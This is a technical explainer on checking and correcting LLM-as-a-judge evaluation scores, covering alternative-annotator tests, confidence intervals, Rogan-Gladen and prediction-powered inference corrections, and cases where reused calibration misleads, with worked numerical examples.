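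1. Leave out one annotator, say Anna. On each item, compare her label and the judge's label with the labels of the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as Anna does, and the share on which Anna matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Anna's share minus an allowance, called ε (epsilon).
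4. Repeat this for every annotator and adjust for having run several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

If Anna calls a response unsafe while the judge and the other two annotators call it safe, the judge wins that item.

The allowance reflects how much cheaper a judge is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The result depends heavily on the allowance. In their experiments, nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05. The suggested values also give a judge the most leeway when it replaces experts, often in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Calderon and colleagues do allow researchers to take those consequences into account.

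The test was tried on six models and ten datasets. With a plain prompt, five of the six passed at identifying sentiment in restaurant reviews. None passed on MT-Bench, although GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label there 68% of the time. Results also varied within a single task. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape.

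A judge can pass more easily if the annotators are weak, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree. Skewed labels also cause problems. In SummEval, a dataset of ratings for machine-written summaries, experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score of 5 for factual consistency. Mistral-7B also gave mostly top scores, so it was the only model to pass on this criterion, although its ratings across the whole dataset had a correlation of just 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues see this as a similarity that correlation misses, but a judge that gave every summary a 5 would also match the experts 89% of the time. When labels are skewed, they suggest giving more weight to the rare ones.

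The original test also requires the same annotators to label many of the same items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha stays about as high. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%.

They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each judge used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass if the human alpha was below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. In one image dataset with known correct answers, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Still,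 passing means only that the judge is about as good as another annotator from the same pool. Neither test measures how often a judge misses unsafe responses.

### Testing a judge without human labels

Where human labels are unavailable, researchers can create pairs in which they already know the better response. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) took ten good responses in each of four languages and damaged them in five ways: cutting off the end, shuffling the sentences, changing numbers, removing names, and repeating sentences. Each kind of damage had a mild and a severe version. The judge, a compressed version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, judged each pair in both orders, which made 200 judgements per language.

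| Language | Chose the undamaged response | Same verdict after swapping the order | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 0.714 |
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 0.700 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 0.550 |

The reliability score is a weighted average of the first two columns, with deductions for favouring one position or longer responses. KC recommends a minimum of 0.65, and only Swahili falls below it, but the weights and the threshold are KC's own choices. KC puts the reliability gap between Hindi and Swahili at 23 points and argues that accuracy understates it, but the published scores give a gap of 16 points, slightly smaller than the 17.5-point gap in accuracy.

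The drop in Swahili is large, but the experiment was small. All 200 judgements in each language are based on the same ten responses, so they are far from independent. The judge preferred the padded response in 25% of Hindi judgements and 7.5% of English ones, but those are only 10 and 3 judgements out of 40. Some "damaged" responses may also be identical to the originals, because the software finds names partly by their capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have.

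Even a much larger version of this test would miss important errors. Because the damage is crude, a judge could do well and still accept a fluent response with a plausible factual mistake. Both responses in a pair are in the same language, so the test can't detect a judge that scores all Swahili responses too low. It also can't show whether the judge agrees with human preferences between two good responses, or whether it recognizes what Swahili speakers would find rude. Those questions require human labels. The method is most useful as a cheap first check, since a judge that often prefers a visibly damaged response is unlikely to be good at harder comparisons.

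### How many labelled items are enough?

An error rate measured on a small sample can be far from the true rate. The table below gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals for a judge that is wrong on 10% of a random sample. The last two columns apply if 5% of the items are unsafe and the judge misses 10% of those.

| Labelled items | Interval for the overall error rate | Unsafe items in the sample | Interval for the miss rate |
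|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4–21% | 2 or 3 | too few to estimate |
| 200 | 7–15% | 10 | 2–40% |
| 1,000 | 8–12% | 50 | 4–21% |

With 50 labels, a judge that seems to be wrong one time in ten could plausibly be wrong one time in five. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many labels. The miss rate is much harder to estimate when unsafe items are rare, because it depends only on those items. A thousand labels that include 50 unsafe items give no more precision on the miss rate than 50 labels give on the overall error rate. These intervals account only for sampling error, and mistakes in the human labels add further uncertainty.

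J is even less certain, because it combines the uncertainty in both sensitivity and specificity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured J for judges grading answers to exam-style questions. When Gemma 4 31B graded maths answers from the smaller Gemma 3 12B, J was 0.64 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.73). When Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B's biology answers, J was 0.09 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.25), so the judge may have been no better than guessing.

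## How can a reported score be corrected for judge error?

Grading more responses makes a judge's raw score more precise but not more accurate, because the judge keeps making the same kinds of mistakes. Researchers can correct for these mistakes with a calibration set of human-labeled responses, but the correction adds uncertainty, and with some judges the human labels alone give a better estimate.

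### Why weak models score too high and strong ones too low

Call the share of responses that people would label correct θ (theta), the judge's sensitivity q₁ and its specificity q₀. In these symbols, the earlier formula for the average raw score p is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

which rearranges to

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

This is a straight line whose slope is Youden's J. It starts at 1 − q₀, the score of a model that gets everything wrong. For the lenient judge in the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the line is p = 0.6θ + 0.3:

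| True score | Average raw score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 |
| 20% | 42% | +22 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

A weak model produces many incorrect responses that the judge can wrongly accept, and few correct ones that it can wrongly reject. For a strong model, the reverse is true. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true score of (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁), which is 75% for this judge. If a strict judge had the two error rates swapped, its errors would cancel out at 25%, so it would score most models too low.

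### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to correct estimates of how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect. Lee and colleagues applied it to LLM judges. If the lenient judge accepts 690 of 1,000 test responses, the corrected score is (0.69 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.65. As a check, if 650 responses are correct and 350 are incorrect, the judge accepts 585 of the correct ones and 105 of the incorrect ones, for a total of 690. The formula also works for win rates, with "people prefer model A" as the positive label.

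The corrected score can fall below 0 or above 100%. With this judge, that happens whenever the raw score is below 30% or above 90%. A raw score of 93%, for example, becomes 105%. The usual cause is too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled items for estimating the judge's specificity on a film dataset, so the estimate had to be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Three of the four corrected values were below zero.

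Putting the wrong quantity into the formula can also produce impossible values. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected values exceeded 100%, and for 28 of them the whole confidence interval was above 100%. The paper treats this as a breakdown of the correction and keeps the raw values. A likely reason is that those raw values are the judge's accuracy, while the formula is meant for the share of responses the judge labels positive. A judge that is 85% accurate on both labels would get a corrected score of (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.7, or 100%, whatever it was grading. Lee and colleagues' published code limits corrected scores to between 0 and 100%, so anyone using it should also check the value before that limit is applied.

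### How uncertain is the corrected score?

The usual 95% interval for a raw score of 69% on 1,000 responses is ±2.9 points, or 66% to 72%. It misses the true score of 65% because it accounts only for random variation in which responses were tested.

The corrected score also depends on two estimated error rates. Suppose the calibration set contains 100 responses that people called correct and 100 that they called incorrect, and the judge accepted 90 of the former and rejected 70 of the latter. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty like this, where n is the number of test responses and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect calibration responses:

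variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

| Source of uncertainty | Term in the brackets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score (1,000 responses) | 0.00021 | 25% |
| Specificity (100 responses) | 0.00026 | 30% |
| Sensitivity (100 responses) | 0.00038 | 45% |

The terms add up to 0.00085. Dividing by J², which is 0.36, gives a variance of 0.0024 and a standard error of 4.9 points, so the 95% interval is about ±9.5 points. Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples by adding one success and one failure to each calibration count, and about two of each to the test count. With this adjustment, the interval runs from 56% to 75%.

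Three quarters of the variance comes from the calibration set. Grading a million test responses instead of 1,000 would therefore narrow the interval only to ±8.2 points, while labelling 400 calibration responses of each kind instead of 100 would narrow it to ±6.3. A poor judge makes the interval much wider, because dividing by J magnifies all the noise, by a factor of 1.7 when J is 0.6 and by a factor of 5 when J is 0.2.

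The correction can make the estimate worse on average. Fiedler points out that Greiner showed this for medical tests in 2003, and it happens in this example too. The raw score is 4 points too high but has little random noise, so its typical (root-mean-square) error is 4.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the corrected score. Reporting the corrected score still makes sense because its interval reflects the real uncertainty. For a model with a true score of 20%, however, correction reduces the typical error from 22 points to about 7.

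### Dividing the labels between correct and incorrect responses

If a model has few correct responses, the judge's sensitivity hardly affects its score, so most of the labelling budget should go towards estimating specificity. Lee and colleagues show that for a fairly accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

They suggest labelling about ten responses of each kind first, to get rough error rates, and then using the formula to divide the rest.

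In the worked example, the formula splits the 200 responses into 112 correct and 88 incorrect. This narrows the interval only slightly, from ±9.53 to ±9.50 points. The gain is larger for a model with a true score of 10%, where 49 correct and 151 incorrect responses give ±12.1 points, compared with ±14.4 for an equal split.

Nobody knows which responses are correct until people have labelled them, so at a true score of 65%, annotators would have to label about 286 random responses to find 100 incorrect ones. If they labelled 200 at random, they would find about 130 correct and 70 incorrect, and the interval would be ±9.7 points. For a mid-range model like this one, balancing the labels isn't worth the extra work. Balancing makes more sense when a team already has labelled responses and only needs to choose which of them the judge should grade.

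### Tests of the correction

Lee and colleagues simulated the same judge at 21 true scores from 0 to 100%, with 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration responses. Over 10,000 runs at each score, the corrected intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. The intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few true scores.

They then used human votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate the win rates of six older models, which ranged from 21% for LLaMA-13B to 85% for GPT-4. In each of 100 trials, they calibrated the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, on a random tenth of the votes and tested the correction on the rest. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 had true win rates of 85% and 79%, and their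 intervals were 21 and 26 points wide, so a typical trial would not have established which was better.

They also tried other judges and checked how often the estimated scores put all six models in the right order:

| Judge | Right order, raw scores | Right order, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes for calibration | 61% | 75% |

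Applying the same correction to every model would leave their order unchanged, because the correction formula is linear. The changes in the table must therefore come from correcting each model separately. This helped with the judges Gemini and Claude Haiku, whose raw scores usually ranked the models in the wrong order. GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked them correctly most of the time, and the small calibration set mainly added noise.

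### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the judge's average error without using sensitivity or specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method and applied it to machine predictions in several sciences. In every application, a confidence interval that treated the predictions as real measurements missed the true value.

The calibration set has to be a random sample of the same kind of responses as the test set. With 200 random labels and the same judge as before, PPI works like this:

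1. People call 130 of the 200 calibration responses correct, which is 65%. The judge accepts 138 of them, or 69%, so on average it is 4 points too generous.
2. The judge accepts 690 of the 1,000 test responses, which is also 69%.
3. Subtracting the judge's average error from its test score gives 69 − 4 = 65%.

The formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) give PPI a 95% interval of ±6.4 points. Averaging the 200 human labels alone gives ±6.6, so PPI barely narrows the interval. With a worse judge, PPI's interval would be wider than the one from human labels alone, because the difference between the judge's scores and the human labels would vary more from response to response than the human labels do.

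Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the judge a weight, λ (lambda):

estimate = human average on the calibration set + λ × (judge's average on the test set − judge's average on the calibration set)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the human average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, even if the judge is biased, so the choice of λ only affects how noisy the estimate is.

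Suppose that, by chance, the calibration responses are slightly better than the test responses. People call 68% of the calibration responses correct. The judge accepts 72% of them but only 69% of the test responses, so the human figure of 68% is probably a little high for the test set. Ordinary PPI subtracts the full 3-point gap and gives 65%. But part of that gap may come from the judge's mistakes, so PPI++ subtracts only a fraction λ of it. With λ at 0.53, the best value for this judge, the estimate is 68 − 1.6 = 66.4%.

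The value 0.53 reflects how well the judge's verdicts predict correctness. In the worked example, 85% of the responses the judge accepts are correct, as are 21% of those it rejects. So for each extra percentage point of responses the judge accepts, we expect about 0.64 more points of correct ones. PPI++ multiplies this by n/(n + m), where m is the total number of calibration responses, because the judge's average on the test set is also slightly noisy. Here the multiplier is 1,000/1,200, which gives 0.53. Using this value shrinks the 95% interval to ±5.5 points.

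### Rogan-Gladen and PPI compared

Chen and colleagues prove that, with a random calibration set and large samples, PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach without further assumptions. Ordinary PPI generally does not reach this minimum.

Rogan-Gladen does worse because it leaves out useful information. A random calibration set already shows that about 65% of responses are correct, but Rogan-Gladen uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. Chen and colleagues' formulas give these 95% intervals for the worked example, with 1,000 test responses and random labels:

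| Human labels | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±17.5 | ±11.7 | ±10.5 | ±13.2 |
| 100 | ±12.8 | ±8.5 | ±7.5 | ±9.3 |
| 200 | ±9.7 | ±6.4 | ±5.5 | ±6.6 |
| 500 | ±7.1 | ±4.6 | ±3.6 | ±4.2 |

These formulas assume large samples, so the row for 50 labels is only a rough guide. A team planning a study can also work backwards from a given precision to the number of labels it needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and an R package for this.

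In simulations, Chen and colleagues varied the true score, the judge's accuracy and the number of labels. PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. With only about 20 labels, Rogan-Gladen estimates were also considerably biased, because the calibration set sometimes contained just two or three responses of one kind.

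They also used human votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same comparisons. Each pair of models had about 400 to 500 votes, and they used a random tenth for calibration. Rogan-Gladen's 90% intervals contained the true win rate every time, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them of little use for telling which model was better. PPI intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30.

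Rogan-Gladen still has a practical advantage. As Fiedler explains, sensitivity and specificity describe the judge, so in principle one calibration set can serve many models, while PPI++ generally needs labels on each model's own responses. If a team has 200 labels to cover ten models similar to the one in the example, PPI++ with 20 labels per model gives about ±17 points for each, while Rogan-Gladen with all 200 labels pooled gives just under ±10. Pooling only works if the judge's error rates are the same for all ten models, and they often aren't.

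### When is it better to use only the human labels?

Lee and colleagues compared two uses of the same human labels. A team can use them to calibrate a judge that then grades an unlimited test set, or it can average the labels directly. With Rogan-Gladen, the judge must be very accurate for calibration to give a better estimate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, and at that level the judge helps only when the true score is close to 50%. At 0.90, it helps for true scores between 17% and 83%. The judge in the worked example, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, would not improve on the human labels alone at any true score.

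Lee and colleagues placed seven judges on this scale, using Chatbot Arena comparisons that involved Alpaca-13B. None qualified, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini qualified when estimating GPT-4's win rate. A judge's result on one task therefore doesn't establish whether it qualifies on another.

With PPI++ the choice should matter less, because setting λ to 0 gives the human-only estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe their method as "essentially never worse" than using the labels alone, but that guarantee is for large samples. With few labels, the estimate of λ is noisy, and the noise can reduce precision by more than the judge improves it.

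*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats using the human labels alone only if the correlation between the judge and people is above 1/√(m − 2), where m is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200. The correlation in the worked example is 0.62, so PPI++ is well worth using there.

The judges in Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test were much weaker. J was 0.14 in half of the six combinations of judge and model pair. In a close contest, the correlation roughly equals J, and the threshold for 49 labels is 0.15. The interval widths suggest that the judges didn't help. By the ordinary formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the 27 to 30 points from PPI++.

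Small samples can also make PPI++ look more precise than it is. The standard version uses the same labels to choose λ and to measure the remaining uncertainty, so its interval is always narrower than the human-only one, even when its estimate is noisier. On a dataset of protein predictions with a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value only 87% of the time with 20 labels. They recommend cross-fitting, which means splitting the labels in half, choosing λ on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. Cross-fitting removes the bias and makes the intervals more reliable, but it raises the required correlation with 20 labels from 0.24 to 0.35.

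*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for such analyses, sets a minimum of 15 labels for reporting PPI results. In its simulations, false alarms stayed at the intended rate across nine statistical tests. But with 15 labels, the PPI++ interval in the worked example would be about ±19 points, which is too wide for most purposes.

Even a cheap, well-calibrated judge can save only a limited number of human labels. In the worked example, PPI++ with 200 human labels is about as precise as 294 human labels alone, and an unlimited test set would raise that only to 324. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows more generally that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the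 paper's experiments were smaller still. The limit matters most for the newest models, since there may be no better model to judge them.

### Correcting ratings

The Rogan-Gladen correction extends to rating scales by replacing sensitivity and specificity with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each judge rating for each human rating. Multiplying the distribution of judge ratings by the inverse of this matrix gives an estimate of the distribution of human ratings.

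Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that rates 1,000 conference papers on a six-point scale and tends to avoid the extremes. They estimated the table from 200 more papers with known ratings and averaged the results over ten runs:

| | Strong reject | Reject | Weak reject | Weak accept | Accept | Strong accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 150 | 300 | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Judge | 40 | 127 | 322 | 312 | 157 | 43 |
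| Corrected | 54 | 150 | 280 | 265 | 195 | 57 |

The correction works well for most categories, but it hardly helps with "weak reject", where the estimate goes from 22 papers too many to 20 too few. The main difficulty is getting enough labels, because a six-point scale has 30 separate error rates, compared with two for a binary scale, and a calibration set of 200 papers would contain only about ten in each of the extreme categories. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or assuming that the judge is never off by more than about one point.

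Most reports only need the average rating, which PPI can correct without a confusion matrix. If the judge's ratings average 4.0 on the calibration set and people's average 3.6, PPI subtracts the 0.4 difference from the judge's average on the test set, so an average of 4.1 becomes 3.7.

PPI++ is no longer guaranteed to be the most efficient method here, because it assumes a straight-line relationship between the judge's ratings and human ratings. For example, answers that the judge rates 3 or 4 might get nearly the same human rating, while those it rates 5 get a much higher one. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the average human rating separately for each judge rating, or fitting a smooth curve. In their simulations, all the corrected methods gave reliable intervals, but the flexible ones gave narrower intervals when the relationship was curved.

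The gain can still be small. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' ratings of occupational tasks with workers' own ratings and found that adding the judge narrowed the intervals only slightly compared with using the human labels alone. Recalibrating the judge's ratings removed their average bias, but so did replacing the judge with a constant equal to the average human rating. An unbiased corrected average is therefore no evidence that the judge has contributed anything. To check this, researchers need to compare the interval's width with the width they get from the human labels alone.

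## When does the correction mislead?

Every correction measures a quantity on the calibration set and applies it to the test set. If that quantity differs between the two sets, the corrected score will be wrong, and its confidence interval won't reflect this error because it accounts only for sampling noise.

### What each correction assumes

Lee and colleagues list what has to stay the same for each method to work:

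| Method | What must be the same in both sets |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | The share of responses that people call correct |
| PPI | The judge's average error |
| Conditional calibration | How often people call a response correct when the judge accepts it, and when the judge rejects it |
| Rogan-Gladen | The judge's sensitivity and specificity |

If people call 85% of the accepted calibration responses correct and 21% of the rejected ones, conditional calibration applies those rates to the accepted and rejected responses in the test set. PPI++ mixes the first two methods, so it can fail when either method's assumption fails.

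A calibration set drawn at random from the test set satisfies all four assumptions, apart from chance differences. The assumptions can fail when a team reuses old labels or chooses the calibration items in some other way.

### When only the share of correct responses changes

The lenient judge from earlier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so a true test score of 65% produces a raw score of 69%. This time the team's calibration set is half correct and half incorrect. The judge accepts 60% of it, which is 10 points too many, so PPI subtracts 10 points and reports 59%. Rogan-Gladen still gives (0.69 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 65%.

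PPI goes wrong because the judge's average error depends on the mix of responses, even when its sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. On average, the PPI estimate equals

J × (true test score) + (1 − J) × (true calibration score)

which here is 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 50 = 59%. The worse the judge, the more the estimate is pulled towards the calibration set. PPI++ gives the calibration labels even more weight and reports about 55% with 200 calibration responses and 1,000 test responses. Conditional calibration reports 56%. All three are further from the truth than the raw score.

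Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of shift by holding the true test score at 50% and varying the calibration score from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. They expect such shifts to be common because teams collect calibration labels in advance, while test data often arrive later in batches.

Rogan-Gladen can fail too if the team chooses calibration items by the judge's verdict. Suppose people label 100 of the accepted test responses and 100 of the rejected ones. In that sample, sensitivity appears to be 80% and specificity 84%, and the corrected score is 83%. Conditional calibration gives the correct score, 65%, because sampling by verdict doesn't change how often each verdict is right. Rogan-Gladen also gives 65% if the team reweights the sample, as with the safety judge earlier.

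### When the judge's error rates change

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Rogan-Gladen's assumption may not hold if response length, style or the type of prompt affects the judge.

Fiedler derives how large the resulting error is. If a team corrects model A's score with error rates measured on model B's responses, the corrected score is off by

[θ(A) × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ(A)) × (difference in specificity)] / J(B)

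where θ(A) is model A's true score and the differences are A minus B. Suppose half of A's responses are correct, and the judge's sensitivity is 6 points lower on A's responses than on B's. The top line is then −3 points. If J is 0.6, the corrected score is 5 points too low, and if J is 0.2, it is 15 points too low.

When both models' scores get the same correction, the formula for the gap between them is even simpler:

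corrected gap = raw gap / J

When J is positive, the correction keeps the models in the same order, so if the raw scores rank them wrongly, it only widens the false gap. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help. Fiedler shows that PPI++ becomes Rogan-Gladen when it has to estimate one model's score from another model's labels. Any method that shares calibration labels has to divide by J, because the raw gap is only J times the true one.

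Fiedler then simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points. In the first set of simulations, J was 0.05 higher for one model than for the other, and Fiedler varied the overall level of J. Even at moderate values of J, the 95% intervals from shared Rogan-Gladen contained the true gap less than 95% of the time, and the bias grew as J fell. In the second set, J was 0.3 for one model and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the other. When the second model's J was 0.6, shared Rogan-Gladen was more biased than the raw scores. PPI++ with separate labels for each model had close to 95% coverage in both sets.

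### The MMLU-Pro study

Fiedler also tested the corrections on four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from each response and asked two judges, Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large, whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. Fiedler used the benchmark's answer key instead of human labels, and a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used only the labels for Qwen's answers, as if Gemma 3 were a new model without labels.

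The gaps below are Gemma 3's score minus Qwen's, in percentage points. PPI++ used labels for both models, but it used the same total number of labels as the shared correction.

| Subject and judge | J, Gemma 3 | J, Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | Shared Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Maths, Mistral | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
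| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Biology, Mistral | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Law, Mistral | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |
| Engineering, Mistral | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

The Gemma 4 judge's J on Gemma 3's answers was 0.64 in maths but 0.18 in biology, with the same prompt in both subjects.

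Biology also produced the worst comparison. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33.0 points behind with Mistral as the judge (95% interval 19 to 49) and 21.8 points behind with Gemma 4 (interval 12 to 34). Anyone who saw only these results would have been confident that Qwen was better. The raw scores already put Qwen ahead, and dividing by J roughly doubled the false gap with one judge and more than doubled it with the other.

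Most of the difference between the models came from sensitivity. Both judges accepted about 75% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, but 98 or 99% of Qwen's. Specificity, which Fiedler highlights as low on Gemma 3, was low on both models, and the difference was small enough to be chance. Since both judges rejected the same share of Gemma 3's correct answers, the cause is probably in the answers themselves. Perhaps their reasoning often had too little detail for the judges to accept without the answer letter.

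The labels may also make the judges look worse than they are. The judges were prompted to assess the reasoning, but the labels record only whether the letter matched the answer key. If a model reached the right letter through bad reasoning, a judge that rejected the answer followed its prompt but was still marked wrong. A similar mismatch can arise whenever a team's labels measure something other than what the judge was asked to assess.

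Using each model's own error rates in Rogan-Gladen removed the confident wrong answer in biology but made the intervals too wide to be useful. With Mistral, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ identified the correct winner but exaggerated the gap. When J is low, PPI++ relies mainly on the calibration labels, and the 239 biology calibration questions probably happened to favour Gemma 3.

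The raw scores sometimes gave the right gap between the two models by luck. In law, Mistral scored them at 72% and 70%, when their true scores were 33% and 31%. The errors were almost equal, so they cancelled out. A team that tested its judge only on this gap would have concluded that the judge was excellent.

Fiedler recommends checking the difference in J between models before sharing a correction, and treating sharing as unsafe if the confidence interval for that difference excludes zero. This check would have caught the biology failure but not the engineering one. In engineering, with Mistral as the judge, the difference in J was −0.10, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.04, which includes zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points (interval 12 to 32), when the true gap was 1.2.

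The reason is that opposite changes in the two error rates can cancel out in J. In engineering, Mistral's specificity was 64% on Gemma 3's answers and 80% on Qwen's, while its sensitivity was 71% and 65%. These differences partly cancel in J, but both push the corrected score upwards. In an extreme case, a judge could have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 on one model, and the reverse on another. J would be 0.7 for both, but swapping their error rates would shift the corrected scores by 14 points. Fiedler does warn that a near-zero difference in J isn't enough to justify sharing. It is safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

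### An invented example with two languages

The same thing can happen between languages. In this invented example, people would call 70% of a model's responses correct in both English and a second language. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 in both, but its specificity is 0.90 in English and 0.60 in the second language, where it accepts many more bad responses.

| Error rates used for the correction | English | Second language | Gap |
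|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 69.5% | 78.5% | 9.0 |
| English rates for both | 70.0% | 80.6% | 10.6 |
| Pooled rates for both | 63.6% | 76.4% | 12.9 |
| Each language's own rates | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |

The model appears 9 points better in the second language on raw scores, although it performs equally well in both. Correcting with the English error rates moves the second language's score from 78.5% to 80.6%, which is further from the true value than the raw score. A report with the corrected score would look more careful than one with raw scores, since it would mention human labels and a published method.

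The pooled rates come from a calibration set with equal numbers of responses from both languages, which gives a specificity of 0.75. Correcting with these rates gives the right average across the two languages, 70%, but makes English look worse than it is and produces the largest false gap in the table. Collot and colleagues advise teams to include responses from several models in the calibration set. Including several languages is also sensible, but only if the team then measures the error rates in each language separately.

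A drop in specificity this large is fairly easy to detect. Among 100 random responses in the second language, about 30 would be incorrect, and the judge would reject about 18 of those. The 95% interval for specificity would be 42% to 75%, well below the English figure of 90%. A drop to 80% would be much harder to detect with 100 labels, and it would still make the corrected score 3.5 points too high.

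### What to check before reusing error rates

A team that wants to reuse error rates for a new model, subject or language needs some human labels from the new setting. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes an audit. The team learns from its existing labels how judge scores translate into trusted scores, then tests that translation on a small labelled sample from the new setting. If the average error is close to zero, the team reuses the calibration. Otherwise it collects new labels or doesn't report a corrected score for that setting.

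One test of the audit used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. A calibration based on one system carried over to a near-copy, a stronger model and a version with a different prompt. The calibration failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, whose calibrated score was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. These results are encouraging, but the trusted labels came from GPT-5 instead of people, and a deliberately unhelpful system is an easy case to catch.

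A small audit can miss errors that matter. In the two-language example, a translation learned from English would predict a score of 77.6% in the second language, 7.6 points too high. At the usual 5% significance level, an audit would miss this error about two times in three with 50 labels and about one time in six with 200. So a team that reports a passed audit should also publish the interval for the average error, which shows how large an error the audit could have missed.

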